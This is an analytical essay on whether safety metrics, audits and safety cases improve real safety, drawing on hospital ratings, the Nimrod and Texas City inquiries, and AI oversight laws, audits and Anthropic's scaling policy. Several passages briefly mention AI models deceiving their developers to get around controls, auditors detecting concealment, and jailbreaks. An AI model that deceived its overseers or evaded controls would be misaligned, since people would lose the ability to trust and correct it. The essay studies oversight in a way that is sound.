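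A surgeon's death rate for a single year is weak evidence of how careful the surgeon is. Bevan and Hood put the relevant death rate at about 2%, and note that one extra death can transform a surgeon's figures for the year. A surgeon who performs 100 operations a year at exactly that risk has about a one in seven chance of four or more deaths, at least double the expected number. Death rates can still change behaviour. Anecdotal evidence suggests that surgeons whose rates are published avoid the riskiest patients, who often have the most to gain from an operation.

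The worst failures in English medicine include the very high death rates at the Bristol Royal Infirmary's children's heart unit in the 1990s, and the murder of at least 215 patients by Harold Shipman, a family doctor, between 1975 and 1998. Bevan and Hood conclude that neither would have lowered the star rating of the institution concerned, because the ratings did not cover those kinds of death.

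The gain from a target shows up within months because the measured work happens every day, but a slightly higher chance of a rare disaster probably won't. An evaluation would then find a clear benefit and no detectable harm, whether or not the target had made a disaster more likely. Propper and colleagues' reassuring result is credible because hospitals admit millions of patients and many of them die. The same method applied to a dozen AI companies would give an equally reassuring result even if they had stopped looking for unknown dangers altogether.

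Some AI harms are common enough to study with the method of the Californian workplace study. Outsiders could count how often models flatter users, give dangerous medical advice or help with fraud, and compare companies that face a new check with companies that do not. For these harms, the workplace study gives good reason to expect that competent inspection would help. It is a weaker guide to whether inspection would stop a model from helping someone cause an epidemic, or from acting against its developer's instructions on a large scale. Workplace rules draw on a long record of what injures people, but controls against AI catastrophes have to rest on tests and argument because the catastrophes have not happened. A year without one is compatible with any of the four situations Bevan and Hood describe.

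The displaced work came to light in Chicago, the nursing homes and the eye hospital because somebody kept a second record that earned no reward. Chicago had a low-stakes exam, the nursing homes had unpublished scores, and the eye hospital had forms on which staff logged incidents. The equivalent at an AI company might be a log of the odd test results staff noticed and which ones anybody followed up. To show that a reporting duty had reduced such work, researchers would need the log from before the duty began, and at present only the companies could supply it.

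## Accident investigations and safety paperwork

Researchers learn very little from counting disasters that almost never happen, but investigators can study a single disaster closely. They can read the files, question the people who signed them, and compare the paperwork with what went wrong. A refinery explosion in 2005 and an aircraft fire in 2006 both happened at organisations with reassuring records, and both led to long official reports. Most of what the investigators found concerns people who trusted a record that contained little information about the danger, although both cases look at first like paperwork crowding out real safety work.

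### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design flaws dated from about 1969, when the manufacturers fitted the pipe, and about 1989, when they fitted the permanent refuelling equipment.

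Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Regulations had required safety cases for British military aircraft since 2002, so that engineers would find hazards of this kind before they caused an accident. The Nimrod already had one. According to the Review's executive summary, which a training company republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the defence manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case. BAE's customer, the Ministry of Defence team that managed the Nimrod fleet, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser.

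BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", many with only a vague note that they needed further work. Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was both open and unclassified. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished, and it deliberately kept the number of unresolved hazards from its customer. QinetiQ sent someone who knew too little about the work to the critical meeting, and later signed off without having read any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, also signed off without reading the reports carefully. When the team dealt with the remaining hazards, it classed H73 as "tolerable".

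Haddon-Cave attributes these failures to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believe a conclusion have little reason to read a long document that supports it. He judged that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident. BAE said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But Army Technology reports that George Baber, who had led the ministry's team, told the coroner that the hazard assessment contained mistakes and could have identified the fault.

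In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) added that the staff at the Nimrods' home base had played no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed. He described a military culture of "paper safety", a phrase that safety engineers took up from his Review. It refers to documents that confirm a conclusion already reached and do not reduce risk. He listed a dozen faults in military safety cases, including padding, which helped consultants justify their invoices and gave a report a "thud factor". Gibbons's simple model predicts such padding when a measure counts work that has no value.

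The Nimrod safety case is nevertheless a poor example of multi-task distortion, which can occur even when every document is true and everyone has worked hard. BAE hid the state of its work, QinetiQ broke regulations by signing, and the ministry's team did not follow its own safety management plan. Most of these failures were also checkable. Anyone who counted the open hazards would have known the job was unfinished, so a more thorough compliance review would probably have helped.

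A later chapter of the Review, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, describes a case closer to the economists' prediction, in which the measured task was saving money and the safety case was part of the work that suffered. The ministry's logistics organisation had a "strategic goal" of cutting its output costs by 20% in about five years. One former senior officer recalled that an officer who wanted to get ahead once had to be on top of airworthiness, the fitness of aircraft to fly, but by 2004 had to be on top of his budget. Haddon-Cave concludes that savings targets and constant reorganisation preoccupied Baber and a colleague, who gave the safety case much less attention than it needed.

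According to the same chapter, a team reviewing the Nimrod fleet in 1998 warned of low staffing, declining experience and a general sense of overstretch. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus". Like the testers who told OpenAI that its model felt slightly off, the crews and engineers had offered a judgment that nobody could confirm with a number, whereas savings were easy to count.

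### Injury rates at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review. BP formed and paid for an 11-member panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, covers all five of BP's US refineries.

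The Panel distinguishes personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, which mostly hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty alarms, which can cause explosions and kill people inside and outside the plant. BP had emphasised personal safety and improved it significantly. Its managers took the falling injury rate as a sign that process safety was acceptable too, which gave them "a false sense of confidence".

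This can happen without any false reporting. Better training reduces minor injuries within a few years, while neglected equipment can make an explosion more likely without showing up in the injury figures. A manager who rewarded the plant for those figures would be rewarding a real achievement that had little to do with the main danger.

The Panel found many problems with process safety. The refineries were late in meeting BP's own standards on equipment inspections, critical alarms and the investigation of near misses, and all five showed signs of complacency about serious risks. The Panel assessed them in 2006, so its findings document poor process safety at that time but not a steady decline while injury rates improved. Under its charter, the Panel was also not to determine the causes of the explosion, which was the CSB's job. The CSB blamed organisational and safety deficiencies at every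 level of the company. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, it called on BP's executives to adopt new safety indicators and improve incident reporting.

BP's error is a more useful warning for AI developers than the one in the Nimrod case, because an organisation can make it without concealment or laziness. A company could publish accurate figures showing that its models refuse more harmful requests each year. Readers might take these as evidence that the models are also less likely to deceive their developer, which the figures do not measure.

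### Safety work and the safety of work

Andrew Rae and David Provan's *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work* (2019) has terms for such cases. Safety work is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, such as risk assessments, audits and training. The safety of work is how well the job itself protects people from harm. Safety work can grow for years without making the job safer, because it has other purposes. One, which they call demonstrated safety, is to show outsiders that the organisation takes safety seriously.

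Their distinction differs from the one between checkable and hard-to-verify work. Bolting a guard to a machine is easy to check and makes the job safer, while a day of discussion about safety culture may be hard to check and still achieve nothing. So an AI company that moved effort from documents to work that is hard to verify would not automatically become safer.

Rae and Rob Alexander, in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (2017), use the term "probative blindness" for activities that make people more confident in safety than the information gained can justify. A simple test for it is whether any result of the activity would have changed the decision. Apparently no result would have done so at the Nimrod handover, because QinetiQ approved reports it had not read. Rae and Alexander drew their examples from past accidents, so they can explain how assurance fails but not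 how often it does.

In his speech, Haddon-Cave quotes evidence from an earlier inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. A former railway inspector complained that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground, and that they seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

*Audit Masquerade* (Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, 2024) examines the corrective actions that followed safety audits and finds that they dealt largely with paperwork and seldom with serious hazards in the work itself. This evidence is more systematic than an account of one accident, because it covers ordinary audits with no disaster afterwards. It doesn't establish that the audits made anyone less safe. Auditors may have found few serious hazards because there were few to find, and the paperwork corrections may have taken little time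 away from other safety work.

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the broadest version of the argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors often examine an organisation's system for checking its work rather than the work itself, and that organisations rearrange themselves to be easy to audit. Audits then become rituals that produce comfort. His thesis is an interpretation of British institutions, and he does not estimate how much harm the rituals do.

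### Diverted effort and false confidence

Safety paperwork can do harm in two ways. The first is diverted effort, the harm in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. An engineer writes a document instead of looking for a leak, and nobody finds the leak. The second is false confidence. People who read the document or hear that it exists believe that someone has dealt with the danger, so they take fewer precautions. False confidence cannot arise in their model, because the principal knows how the agent will respond to a reward and is never fooled.

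False confidence can be large even when the paperwork takes almost no time. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a fleet of aircraft has a serious hazard that nobody has dealt with. A careful review would approve 95% of sound fleets and only 10% of dangerous ones. After an approval, the official could reasonably lower the estimate to

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 2.6%

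But if the reviewers approve every fleet without reading anything, which might have taken them one afternoon, their approval contains no information and the chance is still 20%. An official who cannot tell the two kinds of review apart will believe the chance is 2.6% in both cases, and may cancel an inspection or extend the aircraft's service life.

Paperwork can also divert effort without making anyone feel safer. For example, a team may spend months filling in forms that everyone knows are worthless.

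An AI company that hires writers or uses AI tools to draft its risk reports may free its researchers for other work, which reduces diverted effort. This does nothing to reduce false confidence and could increase it, because the reports may look more thorough even though the people who understand the models contributed less to them. False confidence can also cause diverted effort, since managers who wrongly believe that a risk is under control have a reason to move money and staff elsewhere.

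Both official reports give good evidence of false confidence, but much less evidence that safety paperwork diverted effort. The closest is the Baker Panel's account of "initiative overload". BP's corporate managers had ordered so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded refinery staff, and this "may have" undermined process safety. The Panel also lacked the information to decide whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety to save money.

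### What a disaster can prove

Investigators study organisations where something went wrong, which may make unread safety documents look more dangerous than they are. If 80 out of 100 organisations have safety documents that nobody reads, and every organisation has a 5% chance of a disaster regardless, we should expect five disasters, four of them in organisations with unread documents. An investigator who visited only those five would find unread documents in most of them. To learn whether unread documents make disasters more likely, the investigator would also have to visit the other 95.

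The Baker Panel examined four refineries other than the one that exploded at Texas City, and found complacency and tolerance of serious deviations from safe practice at each of them. This makes its findings harder to dismiss as a story built around one accident. But because the other refineries had these weaknesses too, the weaknesses could not have predicted which refinery would explode.

Hindsight is another difficulty. H73 stands out today because it describes the fire that destroyed XV230, but in 2004 it was one unresolved entry among many, so its danger may not have been plain. Other findings don't depend on hindsight. The open hazards and unread reports were defects on the day of the handover, and would have been even if no accident had followed. There were also warnings at the time. A hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004, and Texas City had two other fatal incidents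 that year.

Neither report establishes what people would have done without the paperwork. BAE's engineers worked on the Nimrod's safety case under a contract. Without the contract, they might have worked on another product rather than searching old Nimrods for leaks. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), in *Safety Cases*, reason that a safety case at least costs money, which an organisation probably takes from some other safety activity. All three work on safety cases at the University of York, so they have no obvious motive to exaggerate the drawbacks. But they assume that the money comes from other safety work, and they do not measure what it would have bought.

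Many organisations with elaborate documentation also have good safety records, and the inspections that reduced injuries in California relied on rules that an inspector could check. Good safety records are hard to interpret too. Published accounts describe successful projects that used safety cases, but Habli and colleagues call these accounts "little more than detailed anecdotes". The projects differ too much to compare with each other, and nobody ran similar projects without safety cases for comparison. The same criticism applies even to careful accident reports.

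### The case for keeping safety cases

Haddon-Cave, the best-known critic of paper safety, told the nuclear engineers that safety cases are "invaluable" if people use them properly. He recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter, write them in-house and give front-line crews and maintainers a major role. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would start by asking how the aircraft might be dangerous instead of assuming it was safe.

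Britain's armed forces kept safety cases but did not adopt the new name. Their manual on the subject, *MASSC*, says that the intellectual rigour behind an argument matters more than the diagram of it. Its worked example, on aircrew competence, warns that flying hours alone do not prove competence, but still relies mostly on evidence such as logbooks, certificates and formally approved orders. Even people who know the Nimrod story well find it hard to support a judgment with anything but records.

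Some critics think that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. The best known is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who sat on the Baker Panel. Habli and colleagues take seriously the objection that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, since someone who has to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. Hiring more staff would not fix the false confidence that this could create. In a review of a paper by Leveson, Wilkinson replied that published data, for example from North Sea oil and gas, do not support one of her criticisms. He also objected that she gave the Nimrod far more coverage than research favourable to safety cases. His objection to relying on one notorious failure is fair, but a good record in the North Sea would not by itself show that safety cases were responsible for it.

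Other defenders argue that the Nimrod document was a safety case in name only. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make this reply in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, as part of a separate dispute about safety cases for AI. On their account, paper safety results from doing safety cases incorrectly. In a proper safety case, developers gather evidence about risk from the start of a system's development until its retirement, so the evidence can change the design. A developer who writes the argument just before release can only defend decisions already made.

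This is good advice, but it defends the method partly by definition. If every failed safety case counts as an improper one, no accident could be evidence against the method. The qualities that make a safety case proper, such as curiosity and a willingness to find bad news, are also among the hardest for an outsider to verify, so a regulator can require a company to produce the document far more easily than it can require the company to think it through.

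A regulator can at least find out who wrote a safety case. At the Ladbroke Grove inquiry, the assistant chief inspector of railways, an expert witness, called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". Senior executives told the inquiry they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' contributions were. This is only testimony, but it fits the earlier prediction that documents and investigation can be complements when the same people do both.

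## What AI safety reviews, laws and ratings check

California's workplace inspectors could check for a list of known hazards. Nobody has a comparable list for advanced AI, so most reviews and laws check whether an AI company follows its own safety framework. The company decides what to promise, and a reviewer or regulator decides what counts as keeping those promises. Together, these decisions determine which safety work is rewarded.

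### Three ways to grade a promise

Homewood and colleagues describe three ways to assess whether a company follows its framework. A reviewer can grade each commitment as written, turn the commitments into a list of controls, or grade the maturity of the company's processes on a five-level scale. They illustrate the maturity scale with a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous levels of ability. The table applies all three methods to that commitment, using hypothetical controls.

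| Method | What the reviewer looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framework as written | Signs that the company makes forecasts | "Compliant", "partially compliant" or "noncompliant" |
| Controls | A named forecaster; a new forecast every quarter; minutes of managers discussing it | Yes or no for each control |
| Process maturity | Level 1: little or no forecasting. Level 3: a consistent process that feeds into management decisions. Level 5: accuracy to match the best human forecasters | A level from 1 to 5 |

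Forecasts are meant to give the company time to prepare safeguards. A company could have all three controls in place even if its forecasts always came a year too late or covered only abilities that existing tests measure. Splitting the commitment into controls makes it easier to check, but leaves the quality of the forecasts unchecked.

In this example, the accuracy of a company's forecasts counts only from level 4 of the maturity scale, but companies usually aim for level 3. At level 5, a reviewer could recalculate the company's Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probabilities it gave and what happened. A perfect forecaster scores zero, and someone who gives every event a 50% chance scores 0.25. But a company may make so few forecasts a year that its score would depend heavily on luck.

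Grading the commitment as written preserves its meaning best, because a reviewer who understands AI could judge whether the forecasts were good. But another reviewer might disagree, and a lenient one could pass almost anything. In the formal models' terms, this method can produce a well-aligned but noisy measure, while controls produce a precise measure that partly rewards the wrong work.

Homewood and colleagues worry mainly that vague commitments make reviews noisy. OpenAI described the risk thresholds in its first framework as "speculative", and a review of commitments that vague could become box-ticking because almost any behaviour would satisfy them. They suggest replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. For example, Anthropic wrote in its framework that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. It could instead have named the conditions that trigger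 a consultation. An if-then rule is easier to enforce, but it covers only the situations its writer foresaw. Homewood and colleagues accept that rigid controls could make a company less flexible when new risks appear.

### What a review costs in staff time

The cheapest review that Homewood and colleagues describe would reward very little safety work. One of the four largest accounting firms would read organisation charts, board minutes and public statements, and grade the company's safety framework as written. The company would choose the date and could then announce that a review had taken place. Homewood and colleagues rate these firms' expertise in advanced AI as low, and concede that such an announcement gives outsiders minimal assurance. The most thorough review they describe adds specialists, staff interviews, system logs and the reviewer's own tests, and takes place every year.

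A thorough review takes up more of the company's time. Senior managers negotiate its terms, employees give interviews and lawyers supervise the release of documents. Homewood and colleagues list this diversion of staff time among the drawbacks, but do not estimate the hours or ask what the staff would otherwise have done. They suggest appointing one employee to deal with the reviewers, which would protect researchers' time, as hiring a compliance manager would. They also suggest an internal review beforehand, which could shorten the external one but would put some staff through the process twice.

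Employees may behave better only around the date of an annual review, much as nursing homes did around their inspections. Homewood and colleagues point out that this becomes an advantage if the review is tied to a model's release, because staff are then most careful when the risk is highest. But the same people are also interpreting the test results just before a release, as the hypothetical team with one month to spare was.

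### Auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check much more than whether a company complies with its own framework. Their four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, describe how much confidence an audit can justify. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Estimated cost | What auditors could detect | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
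| AAL-1 | A few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | $1 million or more | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Extremely sophisticated deception |
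| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, such as hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

"Frontier AI Auditing", published in January 2026, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as a minimum for all developers of frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It describes AAL-3 as very difficult to achieve at the time and AAL-4 as infeasible.

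Much of what the higher levels add guards against lying, which helps prevent falsification but not distortion. AAL-3 would do more about distortion because its auditors could examine any area of concern, follow major decisions as the company makes them, and assess its safety culture.

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole organisation because a sound finding about one model can be misleading. A company may relax a filter or connect a new tool after the audit. Combining components that are each safe may create a danger. The company may also protect its public service well but leave its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, open to theft. Auditors would therefore examine models, computing hardware and governance together. They would also need to know how the company produces its documents and, as a theory of distortion would suggest, what incentives the writers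 face.

Auditors would need deep access. Depending on the level, they would see decision logs and internal risk assessments, interview staff and test a model without its safeguards. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditors would draw an unfavourable conclusion.

When discussing box-ticking, Brundage and colleagues warn of Goodhart's law and add that standards take years to update while AI changes within months. They propose keeping an audit's goals fixed and letting its methods change. Auditors would choose their own tests and widen the scope when they found something unexpected. Unstructured red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave without following a script, would continue alongside the standard procedures because it can find new kinds of failure.

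Auditors would keep their test questions secret so that developers couldn't prepare for them, and would plant data among the questions that could later reveal whether a developer had trained on them. A developer would still get no credit for investigating something the auditor never thought of.

Flexible methods also carry risks, because companies can shop around for a lenient auditor and auditors can cut corners. Brundage and colleagues therefore want an independent body to inspect the auditors, as already happens with the accountants who audit US public companies. They also suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This would expose careless auditors, but not blind spots that all auditors share. If auditors lost credit for disagreeing, they might also stick to the items that are easiest to agree on.

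### What California's law rewards

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its fullest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires each of these companies to:

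- publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of unreleased models;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new model, with the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
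- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them.

An official could check most of this by confirming that the company met its deadlines and included the required sections. The law leaves questions of judgment to the company. For example, the framework must describe how the company reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it releases a model, but the law sets no standard of adequacy. The framework must also describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not require the company to use them. In one analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch". The committee described amendments that would have required annual outside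 audits of compliance from 2030, but the final law does not include that requirement.

A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially misleading statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, so one fine is a weak incentive unless it brings bad publicity.

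Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. A company that commits to consulting outside experts about every ambiguous test result risks a penalty if it fails to do so, and it can avoid that risk by writing that it "may" consult them. Companies therefore have a legal reason to avoid the if-then commitments that Homewood and colleagues recommend. Having to justify changes in public makes it harder for companies to weaken a promise later, but doesn't encourage them to make a strong one at the start.

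The law comes closest to checking outcomes in its rules on incidents. These cover, for example, deaths caused by a stolen or uncontrolled model, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. The law fines companies for failing to report an incident, not for the incident itself. The 15-day reporting deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so a company that rarely looks for incidents will have less to report.

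SB 53 gives some support to hard-to-verify work by protecting whistleblowers. Companies may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks and report a "specific and substantial danger" to the authorities or to their managers. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, give whoever files a report monthly updates, and normally inform directors every quarter. This could help a tester who has good evidence of danger, but one who has noticed only an odd pattern of answers would probably have to investigate it first to meet the legal standard, and the law does not provide time for that.

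### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has a similar design. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On March 27, 2026, she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026), so it was not yet in force in early December 2026.

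The New York State Senate's bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) is stricter than California's law in several ways. Companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten topics, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours of concluding that it happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe it did. A company therefore gains less by delaying its conclusion, but it still has no duty to look for incidents.

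New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their addresses, main owners and contact people every two years, and to pay $1,000 for each day it is missing. Compliance with this duty is very easy to check. A new state office can add reporting and publication requirements, so the paperwork that New York rewards could grow without another vote in the legislature.

The European Union's AI Act imposes a broader duty, requiring providers of the most advanced models to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out it is unclear what this means in practice. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supplies the detail. Regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, which reduces the company's administrative work and legal uncertainty. CSET considers this a strong incentive to sign.

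Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), the part of the Code that covers these risks, companies accept that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods. They can use less advanced methods if those conclusively rule out systemic risk. They also accept that they should evaluate each model throughout its lifetime and keep assessing whether their safeguards work. These principles require more judgment than the American laws do, because someone has to decide what the state of the art is and whether a safeguard works. The Code also calls for open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Such testing is a form of exploratory risk research, so it is hard for a regulator to judge.

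The European Commission has been able to demand information, gain access to models or order recalls since August 2, 2026, according to *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a guide on a website about the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Companies have until August 2, 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Officials could use their access to models to test companies' claims themselves, but after four months it is too early to know whether they will do so or mostly read documents.

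### Letter grades for safety

Ratings reward companies through their reputations. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts used 33 indicators to grade seven companies in six areas. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+. No company got above a D for existential safety, which concerns preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

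The panel could use its judgment to mark a company down for an unconvincing plan, which is not possible with a list of controls. But it relied on public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire, so a company with excellent unpublished research could score below one with mediocre published research. The easiest way for a company to raise its grade may be to publish policies it already has. This helps outsiders and takes little of researchers' time, so a company can improve its grade without making its models safer or diverting researchers from other work.

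### The dispute over AI safety cases

A safety case might avoid the weaknesses of a checklist, because the developer must explain why its evidence shows that a system is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers now mention safety cases in their frameworks, but that few use them and that experts disagree about whether they suit general-purpose AI.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people's beliefs less accurate. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. His objection applies the worry about paper safety and confirmation bias to AI.

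Feakins and colleagues think much of this criticism applies to the safety cases that AI researchers have proposed so far. An influential proposal by Joshua Clymer and colleagues concentrates on the decision to release a model, so the argument is roughly that the model is safe because tests at the end found nothing wrong. Engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues therefore want the safety case to begin early in development.

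One example is the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. The developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training is imperfect, the developer adds a method that makes the model reason about safety rules before it answers. A named person then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Someone writing this explanation has to state at each step what the previous safeguard left unsolved, which a list of controls does not require.

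In the multi-task model's terms, Greenblatt treats writing the argument and gathering evidence as substitutes, while Feakins and colleagues expect them to be complements. Both could be right about different companies, depending on whether the people who write the safety case also design the tests. Feakins and colleagues don't measure how much time safety cases take or how often safety cases change a design, so their paper doesn't settle which relationship is more common.

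Structuring a safety case also does little to reveal dangers that nobody has thought of. The method begins with a list of hazards, and Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which hazards to list for advanced AI. The top-level claim in their sample argument is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", but the argument examines only two hazards, weapons and models that deceive their developers. They offer it as an illustration, but in a real safety case, a tidy diagram that covered so few hazards could easily create false confidence in such a broad claim.

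### Whether the controls work

The OECD found that few of the 20 organisations it studied systematically tested their documented controls against real-world outcomes. The organisations had joined a voluntary reporting scheme that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. According to Bengio and colleagues, most combined numerical measures with expert judgment, but few disclosed their full methods. Organisations that volunteer to report are probably more careful than average, or keener to look careful, so testing controls against outcomes may be rarer elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues also cite research showing that even leading companies often have no system for linking incidents to their safety documents.

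A company's failure to test its controls is a serious weakness, but it is not evidence of distortion. A company may fail to test them because preparing documents took up the time, but also because testing is expensive or nobody knows how to do it.

Another study that Bengio and colleagues cite fits the theory more closely. It found that AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on measures such as watermarking, which marks content as made by AI, and worst on securing model weights. Multi-task distortion would produce this pattern, because outsiders can look for a watermark but cannot see most security work. But watermarking may just be cheaper, and companies have good reasons to keep their security measures secret. A company that had worked hard on security would then still get a low score in a study that relied on what companies disclose.

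The text of a law or a rating shows which tasks are rewarded, and sometimes by how much, but not whether anyone moved effort from one task to another. That also depends on who does the work and what they would have done without the reward. SB 53 would be hard to evaluate even with good internal company records. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so much of the paperwork would have existed anyway. The law took effect for all large developers at once, so there are no similar companies to compare them with.

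## Anthropic's account of how its safety policy directed effort

People who have worked under a safety framework can describe how it changed their priorities, which readers cannot learn from its text. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published such an account in February 2026, as his own view and not the company's. He argues that the earlier policy got Anthropic to build protections it would otherwise lack. He also thinks it may have pulled security work in the wrong direction, and that it put pressure on the people who judged how dangerous the models were.

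Karnofsky's criticism of the earlier design is more credible because he had once promoted it, but less credible because he was also defending a replacement he had led. In 2023 he worked with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to develop the idea behind such policies. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and pushed for the revision for about a year.

### Thresholds and required safeguards

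Anthropic published the first version of the policy in September 2023 and built it on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company had to have a stricter set of safeguards in place. It called each set an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to work them out when it knew more. If the required safeguards could not be ready in time, Anthropic would pause development and release.

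The second version of the policy let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. GovAI points out that all the commitments were therefore conditional in principle.

In the multi-task model's terms, the policy changed the rewards inside the company by attaching a public promise to some safety tasks and not others. According to Karnofsky, anyone who endangered a promised goal, by action or inaction, met resistance from colleagues and could expect the matter to reach senior staff. He thinks most of the policy's influence came from the shared knowledge among staff that the leadership had publicly backed the goal, and less from the threat of a pause.

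### Protections against misuse

The ASL-3 standard required strong protection against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving help it should refuse. The standard applied mainly to chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's main defence was a set of classifiers, separate programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content.

Karnofsky believes the company's models would not have become this resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Researchers worked on the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to do so, but he gives equal weight to coordination. Engineers had to build the classifiers into working products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked and decide who deserved an exemption. Partners that offered the models on their own platforms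 had to run the same classifiers. Many of these people had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a common goal and an officer who met regularly with the departments involved.

Anthropic also counts this as a success, and switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Incentive theory would predict this result for a task that a company names, rewards and can check. Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved as much effort as it received. He asks whether it is better to be highly resistant to jailbreaks on a few topics or fairly resistant on many.

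*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, describes an eleven-month gap in classifier protections that the company did not notice at the time. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its estimate of the past risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A reviewer who asked during those months whether Anthropic used classifiers would probably have been told, truthfully, that it did.

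### Model weights and ordinary security

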